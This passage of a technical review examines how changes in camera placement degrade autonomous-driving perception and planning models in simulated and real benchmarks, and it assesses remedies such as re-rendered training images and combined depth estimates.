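| Test placement | Given true extrinsics | Given the training extrinsics | Trained with randomly rotated extrinsics | Trained on re-rendered images |
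|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0 | 17.0 | 15.5 | – |
| Tilted 10° down | 1.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Tilted 5° down | 3.7 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Tilted 5° up | 1.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| Moved 1.5 m in depth | 1.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| Raised 0.2 m | 9.4 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Raised 0.8 m | 0.3 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 21.4 |
| Average of the six changes | 3.0 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 17.7 |

The network performed far worse with correct extrinsics than with outdated ones. With the camera 0.8 m higher, it scored 0.3% when given the true height and 17.0% when given the old one. Across the six changed placements, using the outdated extrinsics removed about three-quarters of the drop in score. The network had probably learned a response to tiny calibration differences that failed for large ones. A network that uses a parameter may therefore use it wrongly unless its training data cover the range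 of values it will be given.

The team tried to provide this variation by rotating the extrinsics and the correct answers together during training, without changing the images. This raised the score at every changed placement, though only slightly at 5° of upward tilt, and lowered it at the original placement.

In the supplement to their study, Klinghoffer and colleagues also report that networks trained on a single camera placement tend to mark nonexistent vehicles close to the car when tested from other placements. IoU counts such a false vehicle the same way as a distant vehicle marked in the wrong place, although the false one is more likely to make the car brake unnecessarily.

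### Training on re-rendered images

Klinghoffer and colleagues propose redrawing existing training images as if the camera had been in the new placement, a technique called novel view synthesis. The last column of the table shows this remedy. Their method estimates the depth of each image, stretches the image over a 3D mesh of the scene, and renders the mesh from the new camera position. The vehicle labels carry over, so nobody has to collect or label images from the new car.

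They adapted an existing method, Worldsheet, to moving traffic. They trained it on neighbouring video frames, with lidar to correct its depth estimates. To allow for objects that block the view, they compared each pixel with the frames before and after and kept the smaller error. They started from 120° images and cropped the results to 50°, so the method did not have to generate scenery beyond the edge of the original image.

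For each new placement, they trained three networks, with 25%, 50% or 100% of the images re-rendered. The best network always used 25% or 50%, probably because re-rendering adds flaws. The table shows only the network with the best test score for each placement, which makes re-rendering look slightly more effective than it would be in practice.

Training on re-rendered images raised the average IoU from 3.0% with the original training to 17.7%, a gain of 14.7 percentage points. The average loss was 14.0 points, so the method recovered all of it and slightly more. The paper's abstract describes this gain as recovering "an average of 14.7% of the IoU that is otherwise lost", which, read literally, would mean about a seventh of the loss.

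However, the size of the loss depends on the reference score. Klinghoffer and colleagues used 17.0%, the original network's score at the original placement, because they had no real images from the new placements to train an oracle on. Networks trained and tested on simulated images averaged 35.4%, but the team rejected that figure because the training and test images looked too much alike. Measured against 35.4%, the remedy reaches only half of what is achievable. The right reference probably lies between the two.

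All of these scores are low partly because most test images contain only a few distant vehicles. The original network scored 24.5% on real images, which had three more objects on average than the simulated ones. It scored about 19% on real images with the same number of objects as the simulated ones.

Variety in training seems to explain much of the gain. A network trained on original images plus images re-rendered with a 5° upward tilt scored 14.7% at 10° downward, compared with 1.4% for the original network and 16.5% for the one trained for that exact tilt. The added images may have taught the network how to use the extrinsics, or at least kept the extrinsics from causing errors, since images tilted upward can't have taught it what a downward view looks like. A single network trained on the original view and three re-rendered ones averaged 19% across the placements, more than the six specialised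 networks.

### From an SUV's cameras to a subcompact's

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, tested a change in camera layout that carmakers face. Their benchmark, CamShift, places two sets of six cameras on the same simulated car, one with the layout of an SUV and the other with that of a subcompact. The subcompact set is 50 cm lower, with the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together and the left and right ones 20 cm closer. Both sets record the same moment, so traffic, weather and light are identical. The 700 training scenes and 150 test scenes are set in different towns.

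The team, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, trained six detectors that draw 3D boxes around objects. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which here counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre. The results below all come from tests with the subcompact's cameras.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images re-rendered for the subcompact |
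|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1% | 29.7% | 43.1% |
| PETR | 43.6% | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7% | 17.3% | 44.8% |
| BEVDet | 41.9% | 29.4% | 29.5% |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6% | 48.8% | 50.6% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |

Switching from SUV to subcompact cameras lowered scores by 18.5 points on average. Detectors trained on the subcompact lost about as much when tested on the SUV, so the loss comes from the mismatch, not from a worse view. The average position error of matched boxes also grew by 0.34 m.

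The two BEVFormer versions lost the fewest points. They start from fixed points on the map, calculate where each point appears in the images and collect the features there. PETR instead adds a learned position code to the image features, much as Cross View Transformers does, and lost 28.7 points. This fits the earlier study, in which a network that had to learn the camera geometry performed badly with a new camera. Embacher and colleagues give a different reason, that detectors built on a fixed grid are more robust than those that track a list of possible objects. Six detectors are too few to separate the two explanations. The BEVFormer versions and DETR3D also received larger images than the other three, which may account for some of their advantage.

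The team adapted the training data using neural radiance fields. Each is a network trained on all the images of one scene, which it can then render from new positions. Their version uses the labelled boxes to find moving vehicles and models them separately. Training takes about an hour and a half per scene, or more than 1,000 hours for the whole training set.

Re-rendering recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points. This is better evidence than the earlier study's full recovery, because CamShift has a true oracle for the subcompact. BEVDet gained almost nothing, probably because it adapted to the look of rendered images, which the other detectors mostly did not do. Even with no change of viewpoint, it scored 24.6% on ordinary SUV images after training on re-rendered SUV images, compared with 44.2% after normal training.

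### What simulation isolates and what it leaves out

Comparisons between real datasets can't isolate the effect of the camera, because the streets and traffic change along with it. When Philion and Fidler trained Lift-Splat-Shoot on nuScenes and tested it on images from Lyft's cars, its IoU for cars was 21.4%, about half the 43.1% it reached after training on Lyft's own images. The same limitation applies to *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors across nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft.

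Simulation avoids this problem and makes it practical to test many more arrangements. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, replayed identical CARLA scenes through 14 sets of cameras on vehicles ranging from sports cars to a fire engine. Three of their four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view changed. Even a detector trained on six sets of cameras scored 38% to 71% lower on three new sets than detectors trained specifically for each one.

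Bader and colleagues also fitted a formula that uses differences in camera position, rotation, field of view and number of cameras to predict which changes will do the most harm. For three of the detectors, its ranking of unseen combinations correlated with the actual ranking at 0.72 to 0.80. Because position received the largest weight, they conclude that it matters most, but the weights apply to quantities in different units, so their sizes are not comparable. For BEVDet, leaving position out of the formula barely changed the correlation, while leaving out field of view cut it from 0.72 to 0.33.

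Holding everything else constant can also change what a network learns. Calibration in CARLA was perfect, so the sweep measured the effect of unfamiliar images but could not have revealed the larger problem, which is how Cross View Transformers respond to unfamiliar extrinsics. A manufacturer that tested only in simulation might conclude that updating the extrinsics for a new vehicle is harmless.

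Simulated scenes may also be easier to re-render than real ones. In *MV2*, Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues (2026) filmed the same real traffic from a car, a scooter in the next lane and a drone. They trained view-synthesis methods on the car's central camera and compared the results with real images from other positions. The best method's squared pixel error was about 1.4 times as large for the car's left camera as for the central one, and nearly five times as large for the scooter. So moving a camera around one car is much easier to imitate than moving it to another lane. But pixel error is only a rough guide to how useful the images are. Klinghoffer and colleagues saw flaws in their images for the 0.8 m rise, yet the network trained on them had the highest score in the table.

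Some applications need networks that tolerate new viewpoints. *Label-Efficient Bird's Eye View Perception from Monocular Cameras* (Piñeiro Monteagudo, 2026) describes dashcams that customers often install themselves, in many kinds of vehicle and at widely varying positions. That work also used simulated images to study how viewpoint changes affect overhead maps, and found a smaller performance loss after training on several viewpoints. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset in which two complete sets of cameras at different heights record the same real drive, which a direct check of these results would need.

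## Vehicle detection from robot height to truck height

A monocular 3D detector locates vehicles with boxes rather than an overhead map, estimating each vehicle's distance, size and heading from a single image. Kumar and colleagues tested how much such detectors depend on camera height. They reused the CARLA images of Klinghoffer and colleagues, which run from car height to 0.76 m above it, and rendered new ones down to roughly the height of a small robot (0.70 m below car height). At 0.76 m below, the simulated car's own bonnet blocked the view.

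The team trained two detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT, only on images from car height. They repeated the training with three random seeds and reported the median run. The table compares these source models with oracle models.

| Measure | Model | 0.70 m lower | Car height | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP3D, 70% threshold | GUP Net, source | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| | GUP Net, oracle | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |
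| | DEVIANT, source | 8.6% | 50.2% | 6.3% |
| | DEVIANT, oracle | 72.0% | 50.2% | 62.6% |
| AP3D, 50% threshold | GUP Net, source | 41.7% | 76.5% | 41.0% |
| | GUP Net, oracle | 83.9% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| Mean depth error | GUP Net, source | +0.53 m | +0.03 m | −0.63 m |

At truck height, GUP Net still found almost all the cars it found at car height, but it put the boxes in the wrong places. The team showed this by replacing parts of each predicted box with the true values whenever a real car lay within 4 m. Correcting everything raised AP3D at truck height from 7.2% to 82.3%, close to the 85.2% that the same correction gave at car height. Correcting only the dimensions made no difference, correcting only the distance raised AP3D to 39.0%, and correcting the position in all three directions raised it to 80.7%.

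Some of the sideways and vertical error probably comes from the distance error. A detector of this kind finds a car's direction from the image and multiplies it by the estimated distance to get the car's position. If the estimated distance is 3% too short, the sideways position of a car 5 m to the side is off by 15 cm.

### How a small error fails a strict threshold

A mean error of 0.63 m could be enough to remove 87% of a score. If a box for a 4 m car is 0.6 m too near but otherwise perfect, its IoU is only 0.74, just above the 70% threshold.

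Real boxes have other errors too. For a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, a box that is 10 cm too far to one side and 5 cm too high has an IoU of 0.84 at the correct distance, but 0.63 with the 0.6 m distance error added. Such a box can be off in distance by only 0.39 m and still meet the 70% threshold, but by 1.08 m and still meet the 50% threshold. An error of 0.6 m falls between these limits, which helps explain why GUP Net lost 87% of its score at the stricter threshold and 46% at the looser one.

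The 46% loss also shows that the errors vary widely around their mean. If every car were placed 0.63 m too near, most boxes would still pass the 50% threshold, so many cars must have been misplaced by a metre or more. The average error at truck height is nearly harmless for a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead, because it makes the gap look slightly shorter than it is. The larger errors might not be harmless, but neither AP3D nor the mean measures how large they get.

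### Two theorems about the direction of the error

Kumar and colleagues use two theorems to explain why cars seem too near from a higher camera and too far from a lower one. Both theorems start from the fact that raising the camera by ΔH moves a point at distance Z down the image by fΔH/Z pixels.

One theorem covers detectors that learn distance directly from examples, which the paper calls regression. It assumes that the estimate falls in a straight line as the centre of the car moves down the image:

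Z_est = Z_max − βv

Here v is the number of pixels from the horizon down to the car's centre, Z_max is the estimated distance at the horizon and β is a positive constant. Raising the camera by ΔH adds fΔH/Z to v, so the estimate changes by −βfΔH/Z. Cars therefore seem too near when the camera is raised and too far when it is lowered, as happened in the tests.

The derivation is correct, but in real perspective distance varies with 1/v rather than linearly, so the theorem can give the sign of the error but not its size. In the theorem, the error shrinks with distance, but when software applies the contact-point formula with an outdated camera height, its error grows in proportion to distance.

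The other theorem covers detectors that calculate distance from the contact point and the known camera height, Z = fY/y. After the camera rises, the detector uses the new height Y + ΔH and finds the contact point fΔH/Z pixels lower:

Z_est = f(Y + ΔH) / (y + fΔH/Z)

This is Kumar and colleagues' equation in the notation used here. They drop the second term in the denominator, arguing that ΔH/Z is close to zero when the object is far away compared with the change in height. That leaves Z + fΔH/y, which is larger than the true distance. They conclude that this method places cars too far away when the camera rises and too near when it drops, which is the opposite of the regression error.

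The approximation is not valid. The term that remains, y, equals fY/Z, so it shrinks with distance just as fast as the dropped term. The ratio of the dropped term to the kept one is ΔH/Y, or about one half for a 0.76 m rise from 1.5 m, however far away the car is. With both terms kept, the error disappears:

Z_est = f(Y + ΔH) / (fY/Z + fΔH/Z) = Z

On a flat road, a detector that has the correct new height and the correct contact point gets the exact distance. In the earlier example of a car 30 m away, the contact point moved from 50 to about 75 pixels below the horizon, so the calculated distance is 1,000 × 2.26 / 75.3 = 30 m. The approximation uses the old 50 pixels and gives 45 m. When Kumar and colleagues tested a version of GUP Net that used only the ground formula, its mean error at this height was only +0.55 m.

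In the appendix, Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to sloping roads, but they drop the same term in the first step. In a section on unrealistic assumptions, they defend assuming a flat road and treating a car as a single point, but they don't mention the approximation. The closest they come to defending it is a remark that how detectors extrapolate matters, rather than the ground depth itself. But the proof represents detectors only by a random error that averages to zero at the training height.

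### Possible causes of the measured errors

The ground-only detector erred in the predicted direction, by +0.55 m from the higher camera and −0.80 m from the lower one. The formula is exact and the simulator supplies the camera height, so the errors most likely come from the contact point, which the network has to estimate.

Very small mistakes in placing the contact point would be enough to produce both distance errors. For a car 20 m away, the point should move down by 38 pixels when the camera rises to truck height. If the network places it 3 pixels short, the distance comes out 0.55 m too long. At robot height the point should move up by 35 pixels, and falling short by less than 2 pixels makes the distance 0.80 m too short. In both cases the network would be moving the point 92% to 95% as far as it should. This would resemble MonoDepth's partial response to tilt, but it is a guess, because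 Kumar and colleagues did not measure the contact points separately.

It is also unclear why the ordinary GUP Net's errors are much smaller than the contact-point cue alone would produce. A detector that used only that cue and still assumed a camera height of 1.5 m would place a car 20 m away at 13 m from truck height and at 37.5 m from robot height. GUP Net's mean errors were about 0.6 m from truck height and about 0.5 m from robot height.

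GUP Net's design offers an explanation, because the network estimates distance from a car's apparent size (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*). It estimates the car's real height (H) and its height in the image (h), calculates distance as Z = fH/h, where f is the focal length, and adds a learned correction. Camera height does not appear in this formula. MonoDepth ignored apparent size, so results for one kind of network do not apply to the other.

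Vertical position can still influence GUP Net indirectly. Lu and colleagues also give the network each object's image coordinates, because the cropped image features lack location information. The estimate of the car's real height and the learned correction can both depend on those coordinates. The formula magnifies small errors in the estimated real height, and Lu and colleagues show that an error of 0.1 m can shift a car by as much as 4 m. At 20 m, underestimating a car's height by just 5 cm would place it 0.63 m too near.

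Apparent size also changes slightly with camera height, because a camera above the roof captures the top of the car as well as its rear. A box-shaped car 4 m long and 1.5 m tall, centred 20 m away, spans 83 pixels from a camera at 0.8 m or 1.5 m, and 91 pixels from 2.26 m. The increase at 2.26 m shortens the size-based distance by about 1.5 m. This effect could account for the whole error at truck height, but it can't explain the error at robot height. Training GUP Net without the image coordinates and repeating the sweep would show how much of the error comes from vertical position.

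### Averaging the two estimates

Kumar and colleagues' method, CHARM3R, calculates both distances inside one network and averages them. The table compares it with other ways of using the two estimates, all in GUP Net and measured by AP3D at the 70% threshold.

| Distance estimate | AP3D, 0.70 m lower | AP3D, car height | AP3D, 0.76 m higher | Mean error, lower | Mean error, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
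| Regression only (ordinary GUP Net) | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% | +0.53 m | −0.63 m |
| Ground formula only | 1.0% | 26.6% | 5.4% | −0.80 m | +0.55 m |
| Average of two separate detectors | 12.9% | 47.7% | 18.4% | +0.24 m | −0.28 m |
| Average within one network (CHARM3R) | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% | +0.07 m | −0.02 m |
| Average with learned weights | 8.3% | 56.5% | 9.5% | +0.56 m | −0.62 m |

The averaging works even though one of the theorems behind it is wrong. It only requires that the two measured errors have opposite signs, and they did. Some benefit would remain if the ground estimate had no bias, because averaging would then halve the regression error. The gain is much larger than the variation between training runs. At truck height, the three runs of GUP Net scored between 7.2% and 10.8%, and the three runs of CHARM3R between 27.3% and 30.0%.

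The fixed, equal weights matter, because when the network learned its own, it got the best score at car height but lost almost all the benefit at other heights. Training did not reward relying on the ground formula, since regression was more accurate at the only height in the training images. Giving GUP Net a code for each pixel's line of sight that includes the camera's position barely helped at the new heights, much as Cross View Transformers gained nothing from extrinsics that never varied.

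CHARM3R removes nearly all of the average error but recovers only 37% of the AP3D gap between source and oracle at truck height and 16% at robot height. At truck height, its mean error is as close to zero as GUP Net's is at car height, but its AP3D is about half as high, so errors in opposite directions must be cancelling in the mean. According to the appendix, the two trends don't fully cancel for distant cars, but both detectors perform badly beyond 30 m anyway.

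Training on more camera heights helps only at the heights added. Adding images from 0.70 m below car height to the training set improved ordinary GUP Net at that height, but it still failed at truck height. CHARM3R trained on the same two heights did better at truck height. A manufacturer that plans to put a detector on a truck therefore can't rely on adding training images from below car height.

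### Oracles that scored best at other heights

For both detectors, the oracle scored higher at truck height than at car height, and highest at robot height. A better view over traffic can't explain the robot-height result, because the robot's camera is lower than the car's. The geometry is also worse at robot height: at 30 m, misplacing the contact point by one pixel changes the estimated distance by 1.1 m, compared with 0.6 m from car height and 0.4 m from truck height. The robot-height oracle should therefore have scored lowest.

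Klinghoffer and colleagues found similar oracle results for overhead maps, but these are weaker support than they appear because both teams used the same images for car height and above. If the car-height images happen to contain harder scenes or worse weather, every model tested on them would score low, and both studies would find that oracles score better from other viewpoints. Rendering the car-height images again with new random scenes would test this.

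Alternatively, the set of cars being scored may change. Kumar and colleagues use the moderate difficulty class of the KITTI benchmark, which leaves out heavily hidden cars. If the simulated labels record how much of each car is visible, a low camera would remove many difficult cars from the test.

The cause affects how much of the loss comes from an unfamiliar viewpoint. The source model scored 61.5 points below the oracles at robot height and 55.0 points below them at truck height. Compared with its own score at car height, it lost 44.4 points at robot height and 46.6 at truck height. The loss is very large by either measure, so the main finding does not depend on the cause.

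### The conflict with UniDrive

In *UniDrive*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report a much smaller effect. They trained a detector with cameras 1.6 m above the road and tested it at 1.4 m, 1.8 m and 2.5 m. Their method lost at most 3.0 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues tried a version of the same method on GUP Net and found almost no benefit. AP3D at the 70% threshold rose from 9.5% to 10.7% at robot height and fell from 7.2% to 5.5% at truck height.

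UniDrive converts the images from any set of cameras into the views that a standard set of virtual cameras would have recorded, and the detector uses only those views. The conversion needs a distance for each pixel. To estimate it, UniDrive extends the pixel's line of sight until it meets an assumed flat road. If that point is closer than a set distance, UniDrive treats the pixel as road. Otherwise it places the pixel on an upright cylinder at the set distance. It then takes the pixel's colour from where the resulting point appears in the real image.

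The two studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in camera height | −0.70 m to +0.76 m | −0.2 m to +0.9 m |
| Cameras | one | six |
| Detector | GUP Net and DEVIANT | BEVFusion-C |
| Assumed distance | 50 m for all objects, or one tuned value | road nearby, cylinder beyond |
| Detector trained on converted images | no | yes |
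| Streets | different towns for training and testing | six towns, with no stated separation |

Without UniDrive, BEVFusion-C's score fell from 66.7% to 56.2% when the cameras rose by 0.9 m, whereas GUP Net lost most of its score after a smaller rise. Much of the disagreement between the studies is therefore present before any image conversion. Differences in the heights tested explain little of it for raised cameras, because the relative increase was about the same in both studies, but Li and colleagues did not test heights close to a robot's. The number of cameras probably matters little too. Six cameras with an 80° view overlap over at most a third of the full circle, so most vehicles appear in only one image.

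The scoring is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues stored their data in the nuScenes format and used its software, so they probably used its scoring rule too. *nuScenes* (2019) introduced that rule with the dataset. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres, as the CamShift scores do, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A box whose centre is 0.6 m off fails only the 0.5 m limit, but the same error can make it fail the 70% IoU threshold, as in the example of the 4 m car.

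The dataset uses centre distance partly because the overlap rule is so strict for small objects. A pedestrian's predicted box can be slightly out of place and not overlap the true box at all. In the dataset paper's comparison, switching between the two rules even changed which detector ranked first for bicycles. A 3-point loss under one rule and a 47-point loss under the other therefore measure different things.

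The detectors also use geometry differently. BEVFusion-C builds its overhead map much like Lift-Splat-Shoot, which was fairly tolerant of height changes in the earlier CARLA sweep. GUP Net depends on apparent size, which image conversion can interfere with.

Kumar and colleagues describe a version that treats every object as 50 m away. When the camera rises 0.76 m, this version shifts the whole image by 15 pixels, but the point where a car 20 m away touches the ground moves by 38 pixels. Using the best single distance for the dataset raised AP3D at truck height to 12.3%, but no single distance suits both near and distant cars.

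Using the road assumption from the original method would correct the contact point, but it would also make the car look shorter. With the cylinder at 50 m, a car 20 m away would shrink from 75 pixels tall to about 52, and a detector that relies on size would place it at 29 m. UniDrive may therefore work well for a detector that relies on position on the road and badly for GUP Net. To test this, an evaluator would have to run both detectors on the same images with the full method and score them under both rules.

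### Buses, robots and trucks

There is little evidence from real vehicles. *Rotation Matters* (Moon, Bae and Im, 2023) reports that a detector trained on images from a passenger car mostly fails to draw accurate boxes on images from a camera mounted on a bus. This is consistent with the simulated results, but moving from a car to a bus can change the camera's rotation and lens as well as its height.

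Kumar and colleagues tested the other direction with real images. They trained GUP Net on nuScenes, where the camera is 1.51 m above the ground, and tested it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a university campus with its camera at 0.75 m. AP3D for cars at the 50% threshold was 0.02% for ordinary GUP Net, 0.30% for CHARM3R and 28.6% for an oracle. Both ordinary GUP Net and CHARM3R failed almost completely, although the paper presents the difference between them as a gain for CHARM3R. On nuScenes itself, CHARM3R scored 14.8% and ordinary GUP Net scored 18.4%. The streets, the camera and the mix of objects all changed along with the height, so the result can't be used to check the size of the effect in simulation.

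The largest set of real images from a tall vehicle comes from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *BEVHeight*. They collected about 13,000 sequences from a moving truck with its camera at 3.14 m, nearly 0.9 m higher than the highest camera in the CARLA sweep. Their network estimates how high each point is above the road instead of how far away it is. It then calculates the distance from the camera height:

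Z = f(Y − h)/y

Here h is the point's height above the road and y is its distance below the horizon in pixels. On the truck images, BEVHeight reached an AP3D of 41.0% for moderately difficult cars at the 50% threshold, compared with 36.8% for BEVDepth, which estimates distance directly. For large vehicles, the figures were 29.0% and 24.7%. On nuScenes, where the cameras are lower, BEVHeight was about 2 points worse than BEVDepth on the dataset's own score.

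The formula explains the reversal. If the network misjudges the height of a point on the road by 10 cm, the estimated position of a car 30 m away shifts by 2 m for a camera at 1.5 m and by about 1 m for a camera at 3.14 m. In *BEVHeight++*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe this as a limitation for ordinary cars and combine height and depth estimates to overcome it. The new version scored about 1 point higher than BEVDepth on nuScenes.

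These truck results help in choosing a method for a tall vehicle, but they don't show what happens when a detector is moved there from a car. Kumar and colleagues point out that tests of BEVHeight always use the camera heights it was trained on. Yang and colleagues did test unfamiliar camera angles, using roadside cameras on poles. They applied random roll and pitch, typically of a degree or two, and gave the detectors the updated calibration. BEVDepth's score for vehicles fell from 60.8% to 9.5%, while BEVHeight's fell from 63.5% to 51.8%. A point's height above the road stays the same when the camera tilts, so BEVHeight's network can keep predicting the same height while the formula accounts for the change in geometry. The same reasoning should apply to a raised camera, but the roadside test changed only the camera's rotation.

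## Driving decisions when the cameras have moved

Whether less accurate detection makes the driving worse depends on how the rest of the system handles the error. For example, a detector that places the car ahead 0.6 m too close can fail a strict accuracy test, but a car relying on it would only brake slightly early. Most research on how such errors affect driving uses end-to-end models, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path for the next few seconds.

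### Four sensor positions in CARLA

In *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024) moved three forward-facing cameras and a lidar on a simulated car. TransFuser, a model that combines camera images with lidar points, drove the car. They compared a very high baseline position, which they call impractical, with positions close to the rear-view mirror, above the mirror and at the centre of the roof.

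The overall measure was CARLA's driving score. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) defines it as route completion (the percentage of the route covered) multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with every collision or traffic offence. Under CARLA's usual penalties, hitting another vehicle multiplies the infraction score by 0.6. A car that finishes its route after two such collisions scores 36, while one that stops halfway without any infractions scores 50. A low score can therefore mean that the car drove dangerously or that it hardly moved.

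CARLA's traffic also varies at random from run to run. Stelzer and colleagues recorded the data for all four positions in a single run, so every position captured identical traffic. That isn't possible when the models drive, because each model's steering and braking change the traffic it meets. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduces a different driving benchmark, points out that CARLA results change when an evaluator repeats a test and vary considerably between copies of a model trained from different random seeds. Small differences in results between positions are therefore weak evidence that camera position affects driving.

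In Stelzer and colleagues' tests, the positions close to and above the mirror gave better driving scores than the roof centre or the high baseline. A higher viewpoint therefore did not help, although Kumar and colleagues' oracle detectors scored better at truck height than at car height. Every performance measure fell when the sensors' position differed between training and use. Training on a mix of positions recovered much of the infraction score, but Stelzer and colleagues claim no other recovery, so it may not have restored route completion. They also moved the lidar along with the cameras, so the losses can't be attributed to the cameras alone.

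### Planned paths from displaced cameras

In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for camera-only models from nuScenes. They reconstructed its test scenes in 3D and rendered each one from five displaced viewpoints, which took more than eight hours of computing per scene. They discarded four poor reconstructions, leaving 146 scenes.

The table gives two results for each model. Planning error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's over the next three seconds. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user.

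| Camera placement | BEV-Planner | VAD | DiffusionDrive | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 m, 0.22% | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.60 m, 0.06% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.59 m, 0.37% | 0.68 m, 0.28% | 0.67 m, 0.11% | 0.60 m, 0.06% |
| Pitch −10° | 0.54 m, 0.76% | 1.02 m, 0.88% | 0.96 m, 0.24% | 0.70 m, 0.11% |
| 1.0 m higher | 0.57 m, 0.29% | 0.73 m, 0.47% | 1.46 m, 0.81% | 0.69 m, 0.11% |
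| 0.7 m lower | 0.58 m, 0.64% | 0.74 m, 0.22% | 1.21 m, 0.20% | 0.69 m, 0.14% |
| Moved 1.0 m in depth | 0.58 m, 0.28% | 0.71 m, 0.26% | 1.57 m, 0.41% | 0.72 m, 0.13% |

Cho and colleagues' own remedy, VR-Drive, trains on images rendered from new viewpoints, as Klinghoffer and colleagues' method for overhead maps does, but it renders them during training, in a single pass through the network. It also trains the network to produce similar features for an object in the original and rendered views. Without these additions, the same model's planning error rose from 0.63 m at the original camera placement to an average of 0.91 m at the displaced viewpoints. The full method reduced the error at those viewpoints to 0.68 m, removing about four-fifths of the increase. It also reduced the collision rate there from 0.30% to 0.11%, below the plain model's 0.14% at the original placement.

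The training images covered pitches from −10° to 5° and heights from 0.7 m below to 1.0 m above the original, exactly the range of the test, although Cho and colleagues call the displaced viewpoints unseen. When they narrowed the training range to exclude all five test viewpoints, the average planning error was 0.82 m, and the method removed only about a third of the increase in error. The collision rate, 0.13% with the narrower range, was consistent across training ranges, but the planning error was not, although they describe the method as consistent.

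The collision rates are also based on very few events. The test set has roughly 6,000 frames, so a rate of 0.08% means about five bad plans, some of them probably from consecutive frames of one scene.

### Adding geometry instead of viewpoints

Training on rendered viewpoints helps most within the range that engineers chose to render. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this limit by training only on the original images and using geometric knowledge from Depth Anything 3, a large pretrained model. They started with World4Drive, a driving model that already attaches an estimated 3D position to each part of the image. They replaced its depth estimates with those of Depth Anything 3 and also fed the large model's internal features into the planner. They tested the modified model on Cho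 and colleagues' benchmark.

| Camera placement | World4Drive | With Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 m, 0.26% | 0.49 m, 0.32% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.83 m, 0.48% | 0.54 m, 0.30% |
| Pitch −10° | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.69 m, 0.21% |
| 1.0 m higher | 1.06 m, 1.29% | 0.63 m, 0.42% |
| 0.7 m lower | 5.01 m, 5.44% | 0.90 m, 0.46% |
| Moved 1.0 m in depth | 7.10 m, 6.40% | 6.61 m, 5.21% |

The method removed about three-quarters of the added planning error for the raised cameras and nine-tenths for the lowered ones. At a pitch of −10°, the planning error rose slightly, though the collision rate fell. Most of the benefit came from the internal features. Replacing the depth estimates alone increased the planning error at four of the five displaced viewpoints, including from 1.06 m to 4.58 m for the raised cameras.

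Both versions failed when the cameras were moved 1.0 m in depth. To find out why, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the displaced images but calculated the 3D positions from the extrinsics used in training. The planning error dropped from 6.61 m to 0.51 m, almost its original value. Cross View Transformers had also failed when given correct extrinsics outside the narrow range in its training data.

This check is also somewhat reassuring about the benchmark, because flaws in the rendered images did little harm to this model. But planning error is a poor test of perception, since it rose by only 2 cm over the original placement when the outdated extrinsics put the 3D positions about a metre off.

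### Why planning error is weak evidence

AD-MLP has the lowest planning error in Cho and colleagues' comparison. It predicts the path from the car's own motion and uses no camera images, so its error is 0.29 m at every camera placement. Over three seconds, most cars continue roughly as they were going. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that nuScenes consists of relatively simple driving, in which models make too little use of perception. Their baseline, BEV-Planner, also receives the car's motion. At a pitch of −10°, its planning error fell by 1 cm, but its collision rate more than tripled.

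Planning error has a second weakness, which would remain on harder roads. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the model plans, so the test never shows what happens after a mistake.

Feedback can reduce the steering error caused by a moved camera. Suppose a camera has turned 1° to one side without the software detecting it. On a straight road at 20 m/s, the planned path ends 60 m ahead, about 1 m to the side of the human driver's path. If the car follows this plan, the next images show it leaving the lane centre, and the model steers back. A model that always aims for the lane centre 20 m ahead would settle about 35 cm off centre.

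Errors can also compound, because a car that drifts sees the road from positions that are rare in recordings of good driving, and the model may respond badly to them. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in PilotNet, an early end-to-end model. NVIDIA's engineers had trained it on images shifted to the left and right so that it could recover from drift, but on a small robot vehicle it still wandered off a path after a few tens of metres. They suspected that it could correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading. Adding rotated images to the training data solved the problem.

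More recent models have similar trouble. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that end-to-end models that perform strongly in open-loop tests often suffer cascading errors in closed loop. The second version of the NAVSIM benchmark is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It renders camera views from positions off the recorded path to test whether a model can recover from there (*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, 2026).

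### The same displacements in closed loop

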